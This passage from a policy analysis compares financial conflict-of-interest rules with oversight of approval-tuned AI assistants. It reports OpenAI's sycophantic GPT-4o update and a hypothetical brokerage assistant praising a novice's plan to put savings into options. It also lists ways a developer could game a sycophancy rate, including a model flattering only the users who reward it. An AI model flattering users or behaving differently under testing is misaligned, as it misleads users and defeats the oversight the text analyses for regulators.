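The update combined several changes meant to improve how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

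An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a plan to quit a job without savings. A candid reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up signal has a weight of 0.3, the candid reply totals 1.06 and the flattering reply 0.87. With a weight of 1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.5. The flattering reply scores higher once the weight passes about 0.57. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

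OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Its standard tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers and launched the update.

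The user test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If a model has learned to get a thumbs-up, users who test it will probably rate it well.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on April 24 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had judged this unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

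OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain versions early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These were sensible promises, but they concerned OpenAI's own procedures, so an outsider would need the company's internal records to check whether it has kept them.

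### How assistants make money

Companies that run assistants mostly earn money from subscriptions, usage fees and advertising, and each source gives them a different reason to care how long people chat.

A subscription may not remove the conflict. Each extra message adds computing costs but no revenue, yet the company may still want people to form a habit if that keeps them subscribed for longer. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent. The company keeps $19 a month from a light user who sends 100 messages and $10 from a heavy user who sends 1,000. If 10 percent of light users cancel each month, they stay for ten months on average and the company keeps $190 from each. If only 4 percent of heavy users cancel each month, they stay for 25 months on average and the company keeps $250 from each.

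Businesses that build products on a developer's model commonly pay usage fees based on how much text the model reads and writes, so the developer earns more from longer replies. A business sees the bill and can object. Its customers may not have that protection, since a companion app can pay usage fees and still have its own reasons to prolong conversations.

Advertising is the closest match to payment for order flow, because a third party pays and revenue can rise with use. If every ten messages cost the company 10 cents to produce and carry an ad that brings in 20 cents, a user who sends 300 messages a month earns the company $3 after those costs. If that user sent 70 percent more messages, the largest increase in messages per conversation that Chai's engineers reported, the company would earn $5.10. Advertising also gives the company a reason to recommend the advertiser's product, much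 as a broker might favor the market maker that pays it most.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. It said that ads would not influence answers and that it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. In August 2025, it had said that it cared more about whether people got what they came for than about time spent or clicks, but that it also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Both statements can be true even if the company selects models that keep people coming back. To check a promise about time spent, a regulator would have to ask which measures the company used to choose between model versions and how closely those measures correlate with time spent.

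### When no one is paying for the flattery

An investigator who looked only for a revenue motive might have cleared the GPT-4o update. Nobody pays OpenAI for a thumbs-up rating, and OpenAI doesn't mention revenue in its accounts of the episode. A developer that offered its assistant free and without ads could get the same result by training on the same ratings.

Thumbs-ups are arguably a proxy for the firm's interest, because people who like a product are more likely to keep paying for it, and the SEC's proposal did count proxies. But counting them would also turn almost any attempt to please customers into a conflict of interest, and the regulator could spend years disputing the firm's motive without learning whether the training made the answers worse.

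A rule for assistants would do better to start with the reward. The developer would have to identify each training signal that can favor a reply that is worse for the user, whether or not the signal makes money. Many signals would qualify, so this definition could be as broad as the SEC's, but the SEC's second step would keep the rule manageable. The developer would compare versions of the assistant trained with and without the signal, or with different weights on it, and would have to act only if the signal made answers worse for users.

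That comparison is harder to make for an assistant than for a list of funds. A broker can often remove revenue from a formula and rerun it in minutes, but a developer may have to train another model. A regulator could therefore reasonably limit the requirement to major updates and to signals based on approval or engagement.

The remedies differ too. If a broker's only reason to promote trading is the payment it receives, ending the payment should end the promotion. Banning ads in chatbots would remove one reason to prolong conversations, but it would not change a reward for thumbs-ups.

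### The records to request

Under the SEC's proposal, a broker would have had to record the date it introduced or materially changed each technology, how it tested the technology, what conflicts the tests found and what it did about them. It would also have had to record every time it overrode the technology or switched it off, and to keep all these records for at least six years. The table adapts these requirements to assistants and uses OpenAI's account to show what each kind of record could have revealed about the GPT-4o update.

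| Record | What to request | What it could have revealed in April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward definitions | Every signal used in training, where it comes from, its weight, and the date of each change | A new signal from users' ratings and a weaker main signal |
| Launch metrics | The measures that decided the release, and any objections from staff | Favorable user tests, no test for sycophancy, and testers' doubts that the company overrode |
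| Experiment results | Every version tested, including rejected ones, with changes tested alone and together | Changes that looked good separately but may have caused sycophancy in combination |
| Complaints | User reports by date and model version, with a sample of the conversations behind them | Early signs of trouble in the days after release |

The regulator should ask for the reward definitions first because they show what to look for in the rest. If a developer rewards the model for thumbs-ups, good thumbs-up ratings at launch are weak evidence that the model is safe. If the developer rewards it for return visits, the regulator should look for experiments that measured whether returning users were better off.

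Asking a firm for existing documents won't be enough if it never ran the relevant test, as the FCA found with the trading apps. The SEC's proposed rule would have required firms to create the records as well as keep them. A firm without adequate written procedures would have broken the rule even if no customer was harmed.

A regulator should be most cautious about relying on complaints, because people who enjoy flattery have little reason to report it. It should therefore also examine a random sample of conversations that drew no complaint, including some that users rated highly.

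## Telling users about the conflict

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy for a conflict of interest because the firm only has to describe its product and business model, not change them. The firm can tell customers how it makes money, how risky the product is, or whether they are dealing with a machine or a person. This might change what customers choose, and it might also give regulators, journalists and rival firms a claim they can check.

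### What Robinhood told its customers

In December 2020 Robinhood agreed to pay $65 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled customers about payment for order flow and failed in its duty to seek the best reasonably available prices for their orders. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020), Robinhood originally listed these payments on its website as an expected source of income. After a best-selling book and several news articles made the practice controversial, the company moved the disclosure to a separate page in December 2014. There it called the payments "indirect" and "negligible" and promised to tell customers if that changed. From 2015 to mid-2016 the payments made up more than 80 percent of its revenue, but Robinhood did not tell customers, and it deleted the page at some point in 2016. Over the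 next few years, about 150 customers asked how the company made money, and its representatives left out the largest source. In training documents from early 2018, Robinhood told them to "avoid" the subject.

All this time, a determined customer could have found out about the payments. Robinhood published SEC-required reports on them in a part of its website called the "Disclosure Library", and its customer agreements said that it "may" receive such payments.

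The payments mattered because a market maker has a limited amount to give away on each order, which it can use to pay the broker or to give the customer a slightly better price than the best public quote. At least one market maker told Robinhood that large brokers typically left 80 percent of this value to their customers and took 20 percent. Robinhood negotiated roughly the reverse, so on an order with $10 to share, its customer would have got about $2 instead of about $8. The SEC calculated that between October 2016 and June 2019, Robinhood's customers lost a total of $34.1 million on certain orders compared with what they would have got from competitors, even after allowing for the $5 commission that competitors charged.

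Customer pressure doesn't seem to have led Robinhood to correct what it told users. It began mentioning the payments on its main page in autumn 2018, after media reports about them. It also claimed that its execution quality matched or beat that of other major brokers, even as its own staff were finding that most of its figures were worse. It dropped the claim in June 2019, after SEC examiners raised concerns.

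The case is a decent argument for disclosure because Robinhood's public statements gave the SEC something to compare with the company's internal analysis. The SEC could prove the statements misleading without showing that any feature made anyone trade. But the mandatory reports had been online for years before anyone acted on them, so publication achieves little unless somebody has the job of reading what firms publish. Even an honest account of Robinhood's revenue would not have told customers which parts of the app encouraged them to trade.

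### A form that people liked and didn't understand

American brokers and investment advisers must now give ordinary customers Form CRS, a short summary of their services, fees and conflicts of interest. The SEC had the RAND Corporation, a research organization, test a draft in 2018. Nearly 90 percent of the 1,816 people RAND surveyed said the form would help them make informed decisions, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC tests show investors don't understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers*. But RAND's in-depth interviews showed that people had not grasped the differences between brokers and advisers that the form was supposed to explain.

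Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, said the results supported the agency's efforts. Investor advocates disagreed, and separate testing for the Consumer Federation of America (2018) and other groups found that the draft confused investors and might even mislead them. The SEC shortened the form before adopting it in 2019, so customers may understand the final version better.

Asking people whether a notice is helpful has the same weakness as asking them to give a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up. A regulator should instead ask questions with right and wrong answers or, better still, test whether people who get the notice make different choices.

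### When disclosure makes the advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the adviser behaves. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had better information. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose how they were paid, and the people guessing did not discount the advice enough to offset this. As a result, the advisers earned more with disclosure than without it, and the people they advised earned less.

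The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and may also feel justified in misleading someone they have warned. Sah successfully replicated the research in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), but found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice. The evidence that disclosure makes advisers more biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves their clients worse off.

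The effect of disclosure also depends on whether the adviser can avoid the conflict. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers helped someone estimate how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in. The adviser knew the answer, while the other person could see only nine of the dots. When every adviser was paid for overestimates, their advice was an average of 29 dots too high if they didn't have to disclose this and 92 too high if they did.

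In the next experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. The share who took the conflicted payment fell from 63 percent without disclosure to 33 percent with mandatory disclosure, and the share of people who estimated correctly rose from 14 to 35 percent. Most of the advisers who turned down the conflicted payment gave ethical reasons.

This matters for assistants because a developer chooses how much weight to put on user approval, and it might choose differently if it had to publish that choice or its results. A company with investors to satisfy may have fewer scruples than a Pittsburgh resident with $10 at stake, but it has more reputation to lose.

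Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure people to follow the advice. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe an experiment in which people chose between two die rolls for prizes, one clearly better than the other. Some advisers got a prize only if the other person picked the worse roll. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52 percent of people complied if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81 percent complied if the adviser had disclosed it. People trusted the advice less after the disclosure but felt awkward about refusing. The pressure was much weaker when the disclosure came from an outside source, or when people could decide in private or after a delay. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found the same drop in trust and rise in pressure across six experiments.

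Most people probably feel less awkward about disappointing a chatbot than a person. But some participants in the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues kept chatting to be polite, so users may still feel some of that awkwardness with a companion. It is safer for the app to display the notice outside the conversation, so that the companion doesn't deliver it in character.

Training could produce something like strategic exaggeration in a language model, even though the model presumably has no conscience to soothe. If a notice makes users suspicious of obvious praise and the developer still rewards the model for thumbs-ups, training will favor flattery that users don't recognize. A developer could test for this by training one model on ratings from users who saw the notice and another on ratings from users who didn't.

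### The share of accounts that lose money

European regulators required a more specific notice for CFDs. From August 2018, ESMA (2018), the EU's securities regulator, limited how CFDs could be sold to ordinary investors. One condition was a warning giving the percentage of the provider's own retail CFD accounts that lost money. *Annex II Risk warnings* requires the provider to recalculate the figure every three months and print the warning at least as large as most of the surrounding text. Britain's FCA also requires a figure specific to each firm.

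A warning of this kind is much more useful than a statement that investing involves risk. It gives a figure for one company, which customers can compare with a rival's and a regulator can recalculate from account records. Mullett, Smart and Stewart (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Warning Content for Contract for Difference Products*, compared new warnings with existing ones among British internet users. The new web page warning improved people's understanding of the risks on two of three measures. A new warning in a social media post did better than the old one on only one measure, and added nothing if people also saw the new web page warning.

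The study tested understanding rather than trading, and people can understand a warning without acting on it. *Disclosure* (2019), a joint report by the Australian and Dutch regulators, ASIC and AFM, describes a Dutch slogan for credit advertisements, "Caution! Borrowing money costs money". Within six months, more than 80 percent of the population could recite it. Later research found no short-term effect on which advertisements people clicked or what they chose when requesting a loan quote.

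Repeating a warning at the moment of decision may work better. Santorsola, Caferra and Morone (2021), in *The salience of Informed Risk*, had 177 Italian students choose between safer and riskier lotteries, with the option of leaving. A general warning at the start made no detectable difference. When the warning appeared after every choice, 38.5 percent of students left, compared with 19.5 percent of those who saw no warning. But the students who saw the repeated warning could also reconsider each choice, which may have mattered more than the warning's words, and some may have left because they were tired of the message.

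Real trading records can't show whether the CFD warning works, because ESMA introduced it together with limits on leverage. The numbers of clients and trades fell under the new rules while profitability stayed the same, according to Finance Magnates' *ESMA Implies Inspecting Brokers' Pro Clients Practice*. In *The leverage substitution*, Pelster (2022) compared customers of one platform who were subject to the rules with customers who weren't, and found that overall risk-taking fell. But the study concerns the leverage limits, and isolating the warning's effect would require both groups to face the same limits.

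Losses are common despite the warnings. In late 2023, the 14 most popular CFD apps in Britain reported that an average of 75 percent of accounts lost money. Only five of the 14 showed a warning on their main tabs, and users needed about four taps to reach the warnings in submenus. Of the 57 warnings across the apps, 18 left out the percentage of accounts that lost money.

Firms can also publish the required figure and then make it look less bad. Below its figure, the broker Ayondo added that 70.1 percent of the clients who lost money had lost less than £100. The Finance Magnates article *ESMA's 'Loss-Making' Numbers Are Misleading* presents this as useful context. This is reasonable, because the official percentage counts a loss of £5 the same as a loss of £5,000. But Ayondo did not say how much the other 30 percent of losing clients had lost. If a regulator wants the notice to include the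 size of losses, it should specify how to report them so that firms can't each pick a flattering cutoff.

### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, although once a day is enough, and repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The law applies to systems that simulate a continuing human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes customer-service bots and tools marketed mainly for productivity or research. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

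Few users will see the repeated notice. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers, people averaged only a few minutes a day with ChatGPT. Companion users may chat for much longer, but even someone who chats for two hours every night would see only the opening message.

Knowing that a machine wrote an argument also seems to do little to stop people being persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some people that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who got a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved.

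Labels can have an effect in other settings, but not always a useful one. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* that labeling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate, whether they were true or false. A label that lowers trust in true and false claims alike doesn't help people decide which to believe.

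Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that repeated reminders could do harm. They reason that people who seek out a companion chatbot generally know it isn't human, and that a lonely person may feel worse when told that their only confidant isn't real. This is plausible, given the evidence that a session with a companion can relieve loneliness for a while, but it needs to be tested. Researchers could randomly assign companion users to an opening notice alone or to repeated reminders, then measure loneliness and time with other people after several weeks.

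One clear notice at the start that the chatbot is a machine is still worth having, because a child or a confused adult might believe that a person is typing. But that notice doesn't disclose approval tuning, so a user can know that ChatGPT is a machine and have no idea that its training favored agreement.

### Two notices for an approval-tuned assistant

A notice about approval tuning could be as general as this:

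> We train this assistant partly on users' ratings. It may sometimes agree with you when it shouldn't. Please check important information.

Or it could give a measured rate, as the CFD warning does (the numbers here are invented):

> An independent laboratory asked version 4.2 of this assistant 2,000 questions that it answers correctly when the user gives no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the assistant agreed 18 percent of the time. The average for large assistants is 11 percent.

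Any developer could print the general notice without testing or changing anything. It would be true whether the assistant gives in once in a thousand conversations or in half of them, so no regulator could show that it was false.

The measured notice commits the developer to a number whose accuracy depends on how the laboratory tests the assistant. The laboratory should use only questions that the assistant gets right on its own, and should repeat some of them without any hint from the user. If 3 percent of the repeated questions are answered wrong by chance, only about 15 of the 18 points are due to the user's opinion. The margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points either way with 2,000 questions, but with 200 it would be more than five, too wide to separate many rival products.

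When the rate is measured matters as much as the size of the sample. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, so a figure recalculated every three months, like the one for CFDs, could have missed the episode. The developer should have each major version tested before release and report the rate for that version.

A firm that wanted a better number without a better assistant would have several ways to get one:

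- **Training on the test.** If the questions are public, the developer can teach the assistant to resist those particular mistakes. The laboratory needs new, secret questions each time.
- **Choosing easy topics.** Suppose the assistant gives in 2 percent of the time on factual questions and 40 percent of the time on personal ones. A test with nine factual questions for every personal one would produce a rate of 5.8 percent. The notice should give separate rates.
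- **Disagreeing with everyone.** An assistant that rejected whatever the user believed would score zero. The laboratory should also report how often the assistant rejects a correct belief.
- **Behaving well with typical users.** An assistant may save its flattery for the users who reward it, as Williams and Carroll's models did, so the laboratory should play vulnerable users as well, with any memory feature switched on.

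Personal advice is the hardest part to measure, because questions such as whether to leave a husband have no agreed correct answer. The laboratory could use cases where independent judges overwhelmingly agree that the user is in the wrong, as Cheng and colleagues did with Reddit posts. But the rate would then depend on the judges, so the laboratory should identify them in the notice.

### Who would use the number

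Even an accurate rate would not help users much in the middle of a conversation. Someone deciding whether to open a CFD account can apply the loss percentage directly to that decision, but a user who reads that an assistant gives in 18 percent of the time can't tell whether it has done so in the reply on the screen. The notice might help more if it included something to act on, such as advice to ask the question before revealing one's own opinion. A regulator could test that addition fairly cheaply.

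The number might help users more when they are choosing between assistants, especially if app stores displayed it. But people tend to like moderate flattery, and some might take a high rate as a sign of a friendly product.

Regulators and competitors would get more out of a published sycophancy rate than users would. A duty to publish one would have forced OpenAI to test for sycophancy before it released the GPT-4o update. Outsiders can also check such figures at modest cost, as Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 54 models showed. If a developer reports 5 percent and researchers repeatedly find 20, the regulator has much the same kind of case as the SEC had against Robinhood and needs to prove only that a statement was misleading. A competitor with a lower rate has an incentive to point out the difference. ASIC and AFM similarly consider financial disclosure necessary but often not sufficient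 to protect consumers, and they see value in what the media, competitors and regulators can do with it.

Notices about how the firm earns money have a narrower use. If an advertiser has paid for a place in an answer about mattresses, users should see that disclosed next to the recommendation, much as Massachusetts required notices on Robinhood's lists. Such notices might reveal nothing about flattery, since no one was paying OpenAI for the agreeable replies. A developer that truthfully published a rate of 18 percent could still leave its assistant unchanged unless it had some further duty, such as the one the SEC proposed for brokers in 2023.

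## Requiring firms to act in the user's interest

A duty to act in customers' interest can stop a firm from keeping a harmful design even if the firm has honestly disclosed it. Three such duties matter for trading apps: the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, the Massachusetts fiduciary rule and Britain's Consumer Duty. They apply in different circumstances, and a regulator has to prove different things to enforce them.

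### What each duty demands

Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker recommends a securities transaction, or an investment strategy involving securities, to a retail customer. The broker must act in the customer's best interest at that moment and not place its own interest ahead. The rule's text, in eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, divides this into four obligations:

- **Disclosure.** The broker must tell the customer in writing about fees, limits on its services and conflicts of interest.
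- **Care.** The broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation could suit at least some customers, that it is in this customer's best interest, and that a series of recommended trades is not excessive when taken together.
- **Conflict of interest.** The broker needs written policies for finding conflicts and must at least disclose or eliminate each one. Stricter terms apply to some, such as sales contests for particular securities, which it must eliminate.
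- **Compliance.** The broker needs written policies designed to make sure that it follows the rest of the rule.

The rule doesn't define "best interest". According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the test is an objective assessment of how the broker met the four obligations. The SEC's guide for small firms, *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), adds that the SEC judges a broker's care as of the time of the recommendation, not in hindsight.

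The part of the obligation about excessive trading covers only trades that the broker recommended, so frequent trading on an app is not enough to trigger it. The Massachusetts Securities Division found such trading at Robinhood, where more than 200 customers who reported no investment experience averaged at least five trades a day, and some customers averaged between 58 and 92.

William Galvin, the Secretary of the Commonwealth and top securities regulator in Massachusetts, thought the federal rule was too weak and adopted a stricter one in 2020. The Massachusetts rule applies when a broker gives investment advice or recommends a strategy, an account or a trade. The broker must ask about the customer's objectives, finances and risk tolerance. It must also make all reasonably practicable efforts to avoid conflicts of interest, and eliminate or at least mitigate any that remain. Disclosing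 a conflict does not by itself satisfy the rule.

A Massachusetts broker must also give advice "without regard to" anyone's interest but the customer's. *Regulation Best Interest*, by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, notes that the SEC left that phrase out of its own rule. If two funds suit a customer equally well, a broker that recommends one because it pays the broker more breaks the Massachusetts rule. Under the federal rule, the broker could disclose the payment and argue that it had not put its own interest ahead of the customer's, because the customer lost nothing.

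The Consumer Duty, which took effect for most products in July 2023, applies to financial firms authorized by the FCA whether or not they give advice. It covers their work from the design of a retail product through to customer support. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA's examples of bad faith include exploiting customers' behavioral biases to create demand for a product. Firms must also check that a product meets its intended customers' needs, test important communications where appropriate, and monitor how customers fare. The FCA does not hold a firm responsible for every loss, since customers may knowingly take a risk. It also decided against letting customers sue for breaches of the Duty.

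| | Regulation Best Interest | Massachusetts fiduciary rule | Consumer Duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When it applies | A broker makes a recommendation | A broker gives advice or makes a recommendation | A firm designs, sells or supports a retail product |
| What the firm must do | Meet four obligations and not put itself first | Advise with utmost care and loyalty, ignoring all interests but the customer's | Act to deliver good outcomes |
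| Is disclosing a conflict enough? | Sometimes | No | No |
| Main evidence of a breach | The recommendation, the customer's profile and the firm's policies | The same, plus the firm's efforts to avoid conflicts | Test results, customers' outcomes and the firm's response to them |

### The question Massachusetts never answered

In a 2020 complaint, Galvin accused Robinhood of breaking the new fiduciary rule. He alleged that lists such as the "100 Most Popular" and the app's strategies for encouraging engagement amounted to recommendations, and that Robinhood made them without considering whether they were in each customer's interest. Robinhood replied that a self-directed broker does not make recommendations. It also sued to overturn the rule, and in March 2022 a trial court agreed that Galvin had exceeded his authority.

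The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reversed that decision in *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth* (2023). State law forbids "unethical or dishonest" conduct in the securities business but doesn't define the phrase. Robinhood argued that it referred to the industry's existing norms, under which brokers had weaker duties to customers than advisers did. The court replied that brokers had themselves moved away from those norms by giving more advice, calling their staff advisers and changing how they earned money. It held that the legislature had left the Secretary free to define the phrase in response to these changes.

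Robinhood also relied on a 2001 case in which the same court held that a broker who only carries out orders generally owes no broad fiduciary duty. The court decided that the new rule could coexist with that ruling, as a separate tool for the regulator.

The remaining dispute, over whether states can set stricter standards than the SEC, matters most to other states. Robinhood argued that Regulation Best Interest set a national maximum because the SEC wanted to preserve customers' access to a range of affordable services. The court considered this hope too weak to block stricter state rules. It relied on a US Supreme Court decision that allowed lawsuits under state law over carmakers' choice of a cheaper seat belt for the rear middle seat, even though a federal regulation permitted that choice. In this court's view, Regulation Best Interest is therefore a minimum, and states can demand more.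 Brumme (2024), in *SJC Holds Broker-Dealers Serving Massachusetts Customers to a Fiduciary Standard*, warns that national brokers will face the expense of meeting different standards in different states. Brumme represented business groups that filed a brief in the case, but the standards do vary.

The court decided only whether the rule was valid and sent the case back for any questions of fact. That left open whether Robinhood had recommended anything, a question Ropes & Gray called "crucial". The two sides settled in January 2024 before anyone ruled on it.

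The settlement order did not resolve the question either. In the section on violations, the Massachusetts Securities Division cites the ban on unethical practices, together with a general regulation on "high standards of commercial honor", and the requirement to supervise staff, but not the fiduciary rule. The fiduciary rule is easy to confuse with the ban on unethical practices because a breach of the rule also counts as an unethical practice under the same law.

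Some accounts of the case are misleading. Insurance Journal (2024) calls it the first enforcement action under a state fiduciary rule, which is true of the complaint but not of the outcome. *Game Over*, a summary by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, says Robinhood settled charges that it broke state law by using gamification features, among other things. The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's announcement, *Robinhood Agrees to Pay $7.5 Million Fine* (2024), also presents the case as one about gamification. The order's specific complaint about those features, however, was poor supervision.

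Agency Checklists (2024) quotes Galvin's remark that the fiduciary rule "remains the law of the land". This is correct, but the case did not establish how the rule applies to a list or a notification, so neither side can cite it as a precedent on what counts as a recommendation. Anyone drafting a similar duty should say whether it covers lists, rankings and prompts, or make the duty apply even when the firm has not made a recommendation.

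### A novice asks about options

Suppose a 24-year-old with no investing experience has $5,000 in savings and will need it in three months for an apartment deposit. They ask the assistant in a brokerage app, "Should I put my savings into options on this company before it reports earnings next week?" The assistant doesn't ask what the money is for. It calls the plan bold and well-reasoned and explains how to place the order.

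This customer would lose $500 to $700 of the $5,000 at the average loss rate de Silva and colleagues found around announcements with large expected price swings, and could lose all of it.

Under Regulation Best Interest, the broker would first dispute whether the reply was a recommendation. The SEC has no bright-line test. It considers whether a message could reasonably be viewed as a "call to action" and would reasonably influence someone to trade a particular security. A message tailored to one customer is more likely to qualify. The assistant answered one person's question about one plan, whereas the "100 Most Popular" list was the same for everyone. The broker could point out that the customer had the idea first, but the customer was still asking whether to go ahead.

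If the reply was a recommendation, the broker probably failed in its duty of care. The broker knew that this customer had no experience and was proposing to use savings, so although options might suit some customers, it would be hard to find a reasonable basis for such an enthusiastic yes. This would be a failure even if the options tripled in value, so an investigator could show it with the transcript and the customer's profile, without proving a loss.

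The federal conflict-of-interest obligation fits an assistant less well. It requires a broker to mitigate conflicts that give an incentive to a "natural person" who works for the broker, such as a salesperson on commission. An assistant is not a natural person, so if a broker trained one to increase trading, the text appears to let the broker disclose that conflict without mitigating it. The duty of care would still apply to each recommendation. A regulator could close this gap by requiring brokers to treat an assistant's training reward like an employee's bonus.

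The Massachusetts rule would make the case easier because it covers advice as well as recommendations and spells out the broker's duty to inquire. Asking when the customer would need the money would have revealed the apartment deposit. If the broker had trained the assistant on users' ratings because happy customers trade more, the broker would also have to show that it had made all reasonably practicable efforts to avoid that conflict of interest. A notice that the assistant "may sometimes agree with you when it shouldn't" would not meet that requirement.

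Britain's regulator, the FCA, would look beyond this conversation. The Consumer Duty would apply whether or not the reply was a personal recommendation, and separate suitability rules would also apply if it was. The FCA could ask whether the firm had tested the assistant with novices and what it had found. If the firm had reviewed 500 conversations in which beginners asked about options, and found that the assistant had encouraged a clearly unsuitable plan in 90 of them, any further harm of that kind would be foreseeable. If the firm had never done such a review, that omission would itself be evidence against it.

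The duties would differ more if the assistant had said only, "Options can turn a small price move into a big gain. Here's how to buy one." The broker could plausibly call this education, so it would be unclear whether either American duty applied. Under the Consumer Duty, the FCA could still ask why the firm told a beginner about options without mentioning that they can expire worthless.

### Assistants inside brokerage apps

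In March 2025, Robinhood announced Cortex, an AI investing tool that explains why a stock has moved. The company also presented a feature that turns a customer's prediction about a share price into possible options trades. Picking a single trade for the customer is much closer to a recommendation than listing every trade consistent with the prediction, which is somewhat like what a calculator does. Because Robinhood offers Cortex as its own product, it can't easily attribute the output to someone else.

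Robinhood has a different defense for trading agents, which are AI systems that can place orders as well as discuss them. In May 2026, it began letting customers connect outside agents to their accounts, at first to trade shares and soon afterwards options. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), Robinhood classifies these agents as third-party tools and says it doesn't control, supervise or audit them.

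In September, Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, with no technical skill required. Customers choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and give it instructions in plain English. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gives examples ranging from buying $200 of Ford stock to looking for opportunities overnight. Each agent has a separate account. Customers can limit how much it trades and can require it to ask before each order. Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that taking an agent's suggestion is like taking one from the internet or a friend.

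The comparison is reasonable for the Ford order, because the customer has already decided what to buy, but it is weak for an agent that chooses trades while the customer sleeps. Unlike Robinhood, a friend doesn't usually earn money from the trade. If the argument succeeds, the novice in the example could get the same cheerful answer inside a brokerage app without anyone owing them a duty for it. The broker would say the advice came from a third party, and the model's developer isn't a broker.

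Seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives raised this problem in a June 2026 letter to the SEC (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations, when a developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether agents or the companies behind them would have to act in the user's best interest. They also urged the SEC to return to the issues in its withdrawn 2023 proposal.

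American regulators have said more about assistants that brokers run themselves. FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision, added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report (FINRA, 2025). FINRA's position is that its rules and the securities laws still apply when firms use the technology, according to *AI in the Crosshairs*, an alert from the law firm Taft. Plyler (2025) explains in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* that a chatbot's replies may count as the firm's own correspondence or retail communications, which the firm must review and keep. Plyler also advises brokers to test their tools regularly and monitor both prompts and replies.

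FINRA requires brokers' communications to be fair and balanced, whether or not they recommend anything, which gives an investigator another way to deal with the savings case. Praising an options plan without mentioning the risk could break that requirement, and the record-keeping rules should ensure that a transcript exists.

The SEC has left more questions open. Brian Daly, its investment management director, gave a speech on AI on February 3, 2026 (summarized in Charltons Quantum's *Director of Division of Investment Management, United States Securities and Exchange Commission*). Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) reports that Daly acknowledged it was unresolved whether AI tools might count as marketing or investment advice, whether they might require registration, and who would be responsible for mistakes. The speech was still optimistic. MFDF's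 *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026) reports that Daly imagined investors dealing with an AI agent from a fund or adviser instead of a 200-page document.

By October the division's director was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). That is workable for a firm that already knows it is an adviser, but it doesn't help a developer that is unsure whether it has become one.

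The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan to write special rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the Consumer Duty. This approach is easier to defend in Britain because the Duty already covers product design. But the Duty binds only financial firms, so it doesn't cover a general chatbot whose users ask about their savings.

### A duty of loyalty for general assistants

If the same novice asks ChatGPT instead of a broker's assistant, the three duties probably don't apply. US law defines an investment adviser as someone who advises others about securities as a business, for compensation. OpenAI charges many users, but for a product with many other uses. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a publisher of impersonal investment newsletters did not have to register as an adviser. A reply about one person's savings is far more personal than a newsletter, so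 a developer can't be certain of the same treatment.

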